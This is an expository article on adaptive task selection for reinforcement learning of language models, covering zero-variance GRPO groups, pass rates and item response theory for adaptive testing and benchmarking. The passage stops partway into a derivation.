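# Adaptive task selection for keeping reinforcement learning rewards informative

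## How rewards stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones

Adaptive task selection methods choose which tasks a machine-learning model practises on during training. They are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. This learning depends on differences in reward, so if every attempt at a task earns the same amount, the rewards give no reason to prefer one attempt to another, and the computing time is wasted. This happens when tasks are far too easy or far too hard, and because the model keeps changing, a task that was useful early in training can be useless later. Adaptive methods estimate how hard each task currently is for the model and choose the next tasks accordingly. They draw on older work in the statistics of educational testing, where examiners have long asked which question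 would reveal most about a given student, and on the automatic curricula that researchers built for agents in games and simulated worlds.

Most recent work concerns language models. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for how to act on a task. A *task* is one unit of training with its own reward, such as a competition mathematics problem. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. The policy picks its words partly at random, so one rollout may be right and another on the same task wrong. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the result, either by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running code against tests. It is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the current policy solves the task in one rollout. A *curriculum* is any rule that decides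 which tasks the policy trains on and when. The usual baseline is *uniform sampling*, which draws every task with equal probability.

### One update by hand

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, compares rollouts on the same task. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the correct answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, to get the *advantages*, which are +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The update raises the probability of every token (roughly, every word fragment) in the two successful rollouts with strength 1.73, and lowers it in the six failures with strength 0.58. The advantages of the successes and failures each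 total about 3.5 in magnitude. Full versions of the algorithm also limit how far one step can move the policy, and some penalise drift from a reference model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how large this step is. For a group of G rollouts with k successes, the update is a direction (towards the successes, away from the failures) times a multiplier σ = √(k(G − k))/G. That multiplier is the same standard deviation that GRPO divided by a moment earlier. For a group of eight:

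| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, and get advantages that are slightly smaller in magnitude. For one success in eight answers, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives an advantage of +2.475 for the success and −0.354 for each failure.

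In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards agree. Each reward therefore equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task teaches the policy nothing about which answers are right. A group of answers like this is called a *zero-variance group*. The answers may still differ in quality. One correct solution can be rigorous and another a lucky guess, but a checker that tests only the final number gives both a 1. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that these groups can still contribute to other terms of the training objective, such as a penalty for drift or a bonus for randomness. These terms then gain relative weight, which may make training less stable.

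### How often a group has no variance

For a task with pass rate p, a group of G answers is all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a zero-variance group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The formula is symmetric, so a task with a 5% pass rate produces these groups as often as one with a 95% pass rate.

| Pass rate p (or 1 − p) | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | Average rollouts until one success and one failure |
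|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% | 100 |

The last column is the average number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group, 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) both derive this formula. For hard tasks, the average somewhat understates how many rollouts are needed to make a mixed group likely. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is about 100, but Li and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of a mixed group takes 229. Their rule of thumb is that a group of eight is enough for tasks with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9.

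The advantage is exactly zero because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and an algorithm with a different baseline can assign a nonzero advantage to eight identical rewards. But with any baseline, a policy that never succeeds at a task has no success to reinforce. More generally, the *reward variance* of a task with 0-or-1 rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick show that in the simplest case, a policy with a single adjustable parameter per task, the slope of the pass rate has the same shape.

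### Advantage contraction

The signal also weakens well before all the answers in a group receive the same reward. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 these are +1 and −1. At p = 0.9 they are +0.33 and −3, so the many correct answers are each reinforced weakly, while the few incorrect ones are each penalized strongly.

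Subtracting the mean produces the imbalance between successes and failures even without dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, as the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a success's advantage falls from +0.5 to +0.1, a drop of 80%, while a failure's goes from −0.5 to −0.9, an 80% increase in size. With the division, a success's advantage shrinks by only two thirds, but a failure's triples. Across a whole pool, the division moves some weight towards very easy and very hard tasks. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that tasks with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 made up 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it.

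Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in a training run and called it advantage contraction in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems. At several checkpoints, they sampled 20 rollouts for each of 100 fixed questions per difficulty level. By step 240, most advantages were close to zero, while failures had become rare and had large negative advantages. At the easiest, middle and hardest levels, the average gradient per rollout fell from 5.3–5.6 to about 2.

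That drop of more than half in the average overstates how much gradients shrank for a typical rollout. At the start, a few rollouts had enormous gradients (the largest was above 1,700), and training removed these outliers. The median in this run fell by only roughly 15 to 30%, from 2.40 to 2.01 on the easiest questions and from 2.95 to 2.08 on the hardest.

### How much of a real pool is lost

Tasks in a training pool have different pass rates, so the practical loss depends on how many have pass rates near 0% or 100%. Several groups have measured this by running a model over a whole pool before training. Koyluoglu found that untrained Qwen3-1.7B's attempts either all succeeded or all failed on 51.4% of the tasks in DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition-style problems. He et al. filtered mathematics and programming tasks for two models of different sizes, and Bay and Yearick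 analysed published solve rates for a pool called Big-Math.

| Pool and model | Source | Rollouts per task | Never solved | Always solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, Qwen3-1.7B | Koyluoglu | 8 | 34.3% | 17.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork mathematics, 7B | He and colleagues | 16 | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Skywork mathematics, 32B | He and colleagues | 16 | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Skywork code, 7B | He and colleagues | 8 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
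| Skywork code, 32B | He and colleagues | 8 | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |
| Big-Math, Llama-3.1-8B | Bay and Yearick | 64 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 88.8% |

The Skywork rows give the clearest comparison because the task pool stays the same and only the model changes. The stronger model had fewer usable mathematics tasks. The two models failed every attempt on almost the same share of tasks, but the stronger one always solved an additional tenth of the pool. A weaker model instead loses tasks that are too hard for it. When Koyluoglu repeated the DeepScaleR count with Qwen3-0.6B, the share of tasks with unanimous results rose to 62%, and tasks that the model never solved accounted for the whole increase.

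Big-Math appears to have far fewer tasks on which every attempt gets the same result, mostly because 64 attempts give each task more chances to produce a different one. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, 44% of its tasks would yield a zero-variance group, in which all attempts receive the same reward. The "never solved" figures in the table also depend on the number of attempts. A task with a 5% pass rate fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so some of the tasks counted as never solved are hard but solvable.

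When rewards don't distinguish good answers from bad ones, the time spent generating those answers is wasted, and generation is the slowest part of training. In 1,000 steps of training Skywork's 32B model, generating rollouts took 223 of 309 hours, and updating the policy took 27.

### Why larger groups help only slowly

Sampling more rollouts per task reduces the share of zero-variance groups, but slowly. On DeepScaleR, Koyluoglu measured this share during training with uniform sampling at 62%, 48%, 37% and 31% for groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling of the group size removed only about a fifth of the zero-variance groups. A statistical model of the pool predicts that the share would still be about 18% with groups of 256. On Big-Math, each doubling removes about a quarter.

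The reason is that most pass rates in these pools are near 0 or 1. A task with a pass rate of 0.5 is almost never unanimous with eight rollouts, so extra rollouts add almost nothing, but a task at 0.99 is still unanimous more than half the time with 64. No group size produces mixed results for tasks at exactly 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick put these at 11.2% of Big-Math, which is an upper limit because it counts every task with a unanimous result in 64 attempts.

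They also calculated that a group needs 11 rollouts at p = 0.5, and 69 at p = 0.05, for its average update to come within 5% of an unlimited group's. With the usual eight rollouts, the average update is 93% of the unlimited group's at p = 0.5 and 54% at p = 0.05. Using one group size for all tasks therefore wastes rollouts on tasks of medium difficulty and gives too few to very easy and very hard ones.

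Larger groups also leave room for fewer tasks in each step. With 128 rollouts, a step can cover 32 tasks if each gets four rollouts, but only four tasks if each gets 32. Koyluoglu's shares imply about twelve mixed groups in the first case and fewer than three in the second.

### Solved tasks and unsolved tasks

An all-correct group and an all-wrong group have the same effect on the update, namely none, but they behave differently over time. Li and colleagues tracked both while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems, with 256 tasks per step and eight rollouts each. Early on, all-wrong groups peaked near 95%. In the middle of the run the model solved more tasks some of the time, and the useful share mostly held above 40%, though it never passed 60%. After about 600 steps the all-correct groups took over and rose to 40%, while the all-wrong groups hovered around 20%. By step 1,000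 only about 20% of the rollouts still contributed. (These are rough readings of fluctuating curves and do not add up to 100%.)

As training succeeds, the model gets more tasks right on every attempt. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO* that the share of these all-correct tasks kept rising as they trained a 32B model, which left fewer tasks contributing to each batch and made the gradient noisier. After generating answers, they discard any group whose rewards are all the same and sample more. A later section compares this selection rule with others.

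The share of zero-variance groups does not always climb within the first 1,000 steps. In Koyluoglu's uniform runs it stayed near 48% over that period, probably because the policy had not had time to master the task pool. Those runs used eight tasks per step, so they drew about 8,000 tasks from a pool of nearly 38,000, whereas 1,000 steps of Li and colleagues' run amount to about fifteen passes over the data.

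Never-solved tasks are a different kind of loss because the model could still learn from them if it found a first success. When the pass rate p is small, the chance of at least one success in a group of G answers is roughly G × p, or about 8% for a group of eight at p = 0.01. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of tasks were all-wrong in their runs with 1.5B and 7B models. At that rate, filling a batch with tasks that have at least one success requires sampling about 1.5 times as many tasks. They also found that checkpoints with more all-wrong tasks scored worse relative to a rival run (a correlation of −0.86). I'd expect that result from any comparison of a stronger policy with a weaker one, so it is weak evidence that the all-wrong groups caused the lower scores.

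Some tasks may also never be marked as solved, however good the policy becomes, because the answer checker makes mistakes. He et al. found that their checker could still misjudge unusual formats and problems with several answers. If a checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, the rewards are the same as for an impossible problem.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive task selection system repeatedly estimates how hard each task is for the current policy, chooses tasks based on those estimates, trains the policy on them, and uses the new rewards to correct the estimates. It can select directly for reward variance, as in Koyluoglu's Thompson-sampled curriculum, or use a criterion from testing such as item information, which measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of a student's ability.

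*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple way to estimate which tasks are informative. It keeps a running pass rate for each task, averaging the old value with the newest group's result using fixed weights, because a pass rate from only eight or sixteen rollouts is noisy. It then calculates the range of pass rates that keeps the probability of a group all passing or all failing below a chosen limit. With a limit of one half and groups of eight, the range is about 0.08 to 0.92. *DRIFT* uses this range to set the strength of updates rather than to choose tasks, but a task selector could use the same estimate.

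The correcting step matters because pass rates change differently across tasks during training. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, observe that of two tasks with the same pass rate, one can move into the range where groups are mixed while the other moves towards a ceiling where they are unanimous again. Unsolved tasks can also become solvable. In one study of search agents that Koyluoglu cites, about 20% of the distinct queries went from zero to nonzero variance during a run, and a filter applied once before training would have removed them.

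## How adaptive tests measure ability

A test question that a student is certain to get right or wrong gives no information about the student's ability, just as a training task gives no useful signal when every attempt earns the same reward. A test that gives everyone the same questions contains many such questions, so an adaptive test chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Large examinations such as the GRE and the GMAT later adopted computerised versions. Examiners use adaptive tests to measure ability, which they assume stays constant during the test, whereas a training curriculum is meant to raise ability.

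### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models behind these tests. An *item* is a single test question, the counterpart of a training task. The simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, describes each test-taker by one number, the *ability* θ, and each item by one number, the *difficulty* b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

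P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises to 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, the model can predict how a student will do on an item they have never seen.

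Rasch's model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and adds a *discrimination* a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

At a = 0.5, a student one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time, and at a = 2 the same student succeeds 88%. An item with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, because strong students do no better on it than weak ones. Frederic Lord set out a two-parameter model based on the normal curve in *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), and Allan Birnbaum gave it the logistic form above in 1968.

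Birnbaum also dealt with guessing. On a multiple-choice item even a very weak student sometimes succeeds, so the three-parameter model adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

On a question with four options and c = 0.25, a student whose ability equals the difficulty b has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. That chance is 50% only when c is zero, although textbooks often describe b as the ability at which success is 50%.

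Under Rasch's model, two students who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, even if they got different items right. The two-parameter model instead weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination.

### Item information

The general formula for *item information*, the amount by which one answer narrows the estimate of ability, is the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the answer, P′²/(P(1 − P)). An item is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success, and if chance has little influence on the answer. For the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so the formula reduces to

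I = a²P(1 − P)

The information peaks at a²/4, when the student has an even chance of answering correctly. When the discrimination a is 1, the formula is the same as the one for reward variance, which the next section covers. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at a given success rate.

For the three-parameter model,

I = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

Guessing reduces the information an item provides, especially when the item is hard. If the chance of guessing correctly is c = 0.25, an item's maximum information drops from 0.25a² to about 0.155a², and the success rate at which it occurs moves from 50% to 68%. At a success rate of 30%, most correct answers are lucky guesses, so the item provides about a twentieth of the information of an item with the same success rate and no guessing.

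If answers are independent once ability is known, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1/√(total information). To reach a standard error of 0.3, a test needs total information of about 11.1. With a = 1, that takes 45 items at a success rate of 50%, or 124 at 90%. With a = 2 and a success rate of 50%, it takes 12.

### An adaptive test by hand

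Suppose a bank holds six items that follow the two-parameter model. The table gives each item's information at the ability estimate before each question, with the largest value in bold.

| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Question 1 (θ = 0) | Question 2 (θ = 0.52) | Question 3 (θ = 0.26) | Question 4 (θ = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
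| B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | **0.41** | – |
| C | 0.0 | 2.0 | **1.00** | – | – | – |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 | **0.76** | – | – |
| F | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.28 | **0.35** |

Before the first answer, the system assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the estimate starts at 0 with a standard error of 1. Item C is the most informative, and the student gets it right. The new estimate is the most probable ability θ given both the starting assumption and the answer. It is the solution of 2(1 − σ(2θ)) = θ, which is 0.52. The left side is how strongly the correct answer raises the estimate, and the right side is how strongly the starting assumption draws it back towards the average. The standard error is now 1/√(1 + information) = 0.75, where the 1 inside the square root comes from the starting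 assumption.

The system asks item E second because it discriminates better than item D and carries three times the information, even though D's difficulty of 0.5 matches the current ability estimate. The student gets E wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.26 with a standard error of 0.62. The student then answers item B correctly, which raises the estimate to 0.38 and lowers the standard error to 0.58.

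The last choice is between D, which the student would get right 47% of the time, and F, which they would get right only 10% of the time. The test still selects F because its discrimination is twice as high. The student gets it wrong, and the test stops at its four-question limit with an ability estimate of 0.32 and a standard error of 0.55. Real tests continue until the standard error reaches a target or the test reaches a maximum length.

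The system calculates information at its current ability estimate, which may be far from the true ability after only a few answers. Zhuang and colleagues describe an alternative for this early stage that scores each item by how well it separates the current estimate from all the abilities in a surrounding window. The window starts wide and narrows as answers accumulate.

### When the most informative question is optimal

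Test designers used the rule for decades without a proof that it was optimal. *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025) proved that a version of it is optimal in the long run. After each answer, the algorithm estimates the test-taker's ability as the level at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. It then picks the question that would be most informative if that estimate were exact.

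Suppose an examiner tolerates an error of up to ε in the estimate. After T questions, the probability of a larger error falls roughly as exp(−T × I* × ε²/2), where I* is the information of the best possible question. No method whose estimates converge on the truth can achieve a faster rate. To keep that probability at or below δ, the examiner needs about 2 ln(1/δ)/(I*ε²) questions. The proof was difficult because choosing good questions requires a good estimate, which itself depends on having asked good questions. Kim and colleagues solved this by showing that a short opening phase brings the estimate close enough to the truth for nearly all later questions to be close to optimal.

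For Rasch's model, I* is 0.25. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives 460 extra questions for each tenfold cut in the error probability, and in simulations the algorithm needed about 490. Its advantage over simpler methods was modest. At a target error probability of 5%, the algorithm stopped after 792 questions on average, compared with 849 when difficulties were drawn at random from within one unit of the true ability and 1,003 when every question was one unit above that ability. An examiner who didn't know the student's level would have to draw difficulties from a much wider range, so adaptive selection would save more questions.

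The theorem requires a single ability, a known success curve that depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and a continuous range of difficulties that includes the best one. It doesn't cover a bank like the one above, where discrimination varies between items, and its guarantees concern very long tests and small errors. The best success rate also depends on the curve. It is one half for the logistic curve, but Kim and colleagues' algorithm aimed for 75% with another smooth curve they simulated.

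### What operational tests add

An adaptive test needs item parameters before it can start. In *calibration*, examiners give the items to many test-takers and find the abilities and item parameters that best explain the answers. The calibrated items form an item bank.

These answers determine only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so separate calibrations can place zero at different points. *Linking* puts them on a common scale, usually through *anchor items* that appear in both. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 last year and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 this year. Adding 0.5 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties aligns the two scales. If the spread differs, examiners also multiply by the ratio of the two standard deviations.

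Separately calibrated sets of items can be linked through shared test-takers instead of shared items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in ATLAS, an adaptive testing system for language models described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items and calibrated each subset separately. Because every model had answered every item, they could use the models to link the subsets.

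Anchors also reveal *item drift*, a change in an item's difficulty over time. If the third anchor above had come out at −0.5 this year, it would have become a full unit easier relative to the other two. Its answer might have leaked, and examiners would remove it from the link. Benchmark questions drift in the same way when they enter a language model's training data. Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to do better on benchmarks released before their training data was created than on later ones.

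Selecting the most informative items makes leaks more likely, because almost everyone gets the same few highly discriminating items. Examiners therefore limit *exposure*, the share of test-takers who see an item. The Sympson–Hetter method gives a selected item only with a certain probability. If an item would otherwise go to 60% of test-takers and the limit is 20%, that probability is one third. ATLAS more simply picks at random from the five most informative items. This kept exposure rates below 12%, and any two models' tests shared 11 to 23% of their items on average.

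Another method, a-stratified selection, saves the most discriminating items for later in the test because they are informative only when their difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability. When difficulty and ability differ by two units, an item with discrimination a = 2 provides less information (0.07) than one with a = 0.8 (0.09), although it provides six times as much when they match. Early in a test, the ability estimate may well be off by two units, so using the most discriminating items then would waste them.

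An item's information also doesn't depend on its topic, so if the algebra items in a bank discriminate best, a mathematics test could consist almost entirely of algebra. Examiners prevent this with *content balancing*, which sets quotas or priorities for each topic.

### Adaptive tests on language models

Researchers can calibrate benchmark questions using existing answers from hundreds of language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used such answers in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to follow models through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using answers from 102 pretrained language models. They then tested six other language models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, their method, Fluid Benchmarking, repeatedly chose the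 most informative remaining item until it had given a fixed number of items.

They compared this with random sets of items, scored either by plain accuracy or by an IRT ability estimate. The table shows three of their measures. Rank distance is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same skill. Noise is the total size of the changes between successive checkpoints divided by the net change over the run, so a steady climb scores about 1. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between training time and score, and it falls when a benchmark stops showing progress.

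| Items | Method | Rank distance | Noise | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random items, IRT | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Random items, IRT | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Random items, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
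| 500 | Random items, IRT | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the method's improvement in rank distance, while adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in noise. With 500 randomly chosen items, IRT scoring alone was slightly noisier than accuracy.

Fifty adaptive items also beat full-benchmark accuracy on all three measures. The noise comparison (6.5 against 23.8) probably exaggerates the difference, because the measure divides by the net change and a benchmark on which a model barely improved can dominate the average. That would also explain why the complete benchmarks look noisier than random samples of 500 items.

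The test items have to change during training because the most informative ones depend on the model's ability. Hofmann and colleagues first simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. As ability rose steadily from −7 to +7, the most informative items went from very easy to very hard. The same shift occurred in a real training run of OLMo1-7B, an open model, for which Fluid Benchmarking selected easy items at the early checkpoints and gradually harder ones later.

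This shift delays saturation. Once a model answers most questions correctly, a random sample consists mainly of items that can no longer show improvement. Over the last 30% of training of the related OLMo2-7B, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising. Over the whole run, monotonicity was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive estimate. The shift also reduces noise, because informative items give a smaller standard error. With 100 HellaSwag items, noise averaged 3.8 for accuracy, 12.0 for IRT on random items and 2.0 for Fluid Benchmarking.

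The number of items needed also varies during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test of OLMo1-7B once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The tests needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 in the middle.

Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, because these usually discriminate poorly. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge, random selection included an average of 0.75 questions that reviewers had marked as mislabelled, while Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01.

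ATLAS applies the three-parameter model to finished models. On HellaSwag, it estimated ability with an average error of 0.157 from 41 items, compared with 0.240 from 100 random items. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the errors were much closer, at 0.155 from 70 items and 0.167 from 100 random ones. ATLAS can also distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Two models each got 83.3% of WinoGrande right, but Li and colleagues estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder and more discriminating items.

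Adaptive selection helps less when the aim is to predict a model's score on the full benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) tested this on eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items the advantage shrank to 4 to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The full score averages all the items, including the uninformative ones, and a random sample represents that average well.

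### Measuring progress when the tasks change

If a curriculum always selects tasks whose difficulty equals the policy's ability, the average reward stays at 0.5 however much the policy improves, so it can't be used to measure progress. The table shows such a policy under Rasch's model.

| Stage of training | Ability | Difficulty of selected tasks | Success on selected tasks | Success on fixed tasks with b = 0 |
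|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1 | −1 | 50% | 27% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Late | 2 | 2 | 50% | 88% |

The reward curve stays flat even as the policy goes from failing most of the fixed tasks to solving nearly all of them. The curve can even fall. If ability rises from −1 to 1 while the difficulty of the selected tasks rises from −1 to 1.5, success drops from 50% to 38%, and someone who looked only at the reward might stop a successful run.

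One remedy is to evaluate the policy regularly on a fixed anchor set that it never trains on. With 200 anchor tasks and one rollout each, the standard error of the success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Each evaluation takes 200 rollouts, compared with 2,048 for a training step with 256 tasks and eight rollouts each. The anchor set needs a wide range of difficulties, or it will saturate like any other fixed benchmark.

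The alternative is to estimate ability from the training tasks, provided that their difficulties are on a linked scale. Under Rasch's model, a policy that solves a fraction p of tasks of difficulty b has an estimated ability of b + ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% success rate therefore gives an estimated ability of −1 on the early tasks and 2 on the late ones. The difficulties must come from a fixed reference, such as a calibration on other models. If the system defines difficulty by the current policy's failure rate, the scale shifts as the policy improves, and the estimates again fail to show progress.

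Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that ability estimates can carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. They split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part and estimated each model's ability from the easy part alone. Using item parameters calibrated on other models, they then predicted how the model's results on the hard part would change with more training compute. The predictions were generally close to the actual results. The approach also worked between separate tests, from an easier to a harder set of school science questions and from the 2024 to the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

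Those models were not training on the test questions, whereas a reinforcement learning policy trains on the tasks used to measure it. If it practises geometry, geometry tasks become easier for it relative to algebra tasks. This amounts to item drift, and it makes ability estimates based on the old difficulties misleading. If the success rate on an anchor set kept out of training stops rising while estimated ability keeps climbing, the difficulties are probably out of date. A later section covers methods that refit an IRT model during training.

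### Few test-takers and several abilities

Human exams usually have thousands of test-takers, whereas a study of language models may have only one or two hundred models. The discrimination parameter is the hardest to estimate from so few. If every model above some ability happens to answer an item correctly and every model below it answers incorrectly, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

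Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability with up to 192 models. They split the models into halves, calibrated the items on each half separately, and looked at the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar test. An adaptive test preferentially selects these overestimated items. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an item whose true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value provides about a thirteenth of the calculated information at a given success rate. The test would then report a standard error that is far too small and stop too early.

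Adding prior distributions to the fit pulled extreme discriminations back towards typical values and raised retention to 68% and 76%. Rasch's model would avoid the problem by giving every item the same discrimination, but that assumption did not fit the data on any of the eight benchmarks. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on at most one benchmark.

Truong and colleagues instead extracted more information from each test-taker. A language model can attempt the same question many times, so they fitted the IRT model to success probabilities rather than to single right or wrong answers. In simulations of Rasch's model, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, whereas single answers required at least 64. But the simulated probabilities had a standard error of only 0.01, which takes 2,500 rollouts per question at a success rate of one half. With a group of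 eight rollouts, the standard error is about 0.18. The result therefore shows what repeated sampling can achieve with thousands of rollouts per question, but it is weak evidence about calibrating tasks from ordinary training groups.

Li and colleagues had far more models for ATLAS, over 3,000 from a public leaderboard. Many were closely related, including 321 from the Mixtral family, so they offered less independent evidence than 3,000 unrelated models would. Hofmann and colleagues had excluded fine-tuned and merged models for this reason. ATLAS still transferred fairly well to models outside its calibration set on a science benchmark. With its strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.084 for randomly held-out models, 0.091 when the Mixtral family was left out of calibration, and 0.126 for models released after those in the calibration set.

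Another problem arises when a new model is stronger than all the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item no calibration model has solved receives the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and their difficulty ratings don't separate the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. The only solution is to recalibrate with newer models.

A single ability score may also be too little to describe a model. Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across all six benchmarks. For Amber-6.7B, another open model, this ability rose during training even on TruthfulQA, where the model was becoming less truthful. The fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models on their safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%.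 Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that scored high on one benchmark tended to score low on another.

Hofmann and colleagues tried modelling two to five abilities within individual benchmarks, but this did not consistently improve fit, so they kept one ability per benchmark. Their results support using a separate ability scale for each domain in a training pool that mixes mathematics, code and other skills.

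Even a separate scale needs items that differ enough. Truong and colleagues used smaller models and 50 questions per benchmark to try to predict which of several training datasets would give the best one-billion-parameter model. Their method failed on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ, which they attributed to the narrow range of item parameters. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of the difficulties was 0.19, against 0.55 on the harder science benchmark. The HellaSwag result is compatible with the success of Fluid Benchmarking, which followed mostly larger models over entire training runs, because the abilities of those models changed far more than ability differs between small models trained on different data.

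## Whether the most informative task is also the best one to learn from

In the simplest model of test answers, tasks with a pass rate of one half are the best choice both for measuring a student's ability and for improving a policy. This depends on assumptions that often fail in training, where a policy can learn nothing useful from a task with an ideal pass rate.

### Where the two rules agree

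In the two-parameter model, p = σ(a(θ − b)), the pass rate rises with ability θ at a rate that depends on the discrimination a:

dp/dθ = a·p(1 − p)

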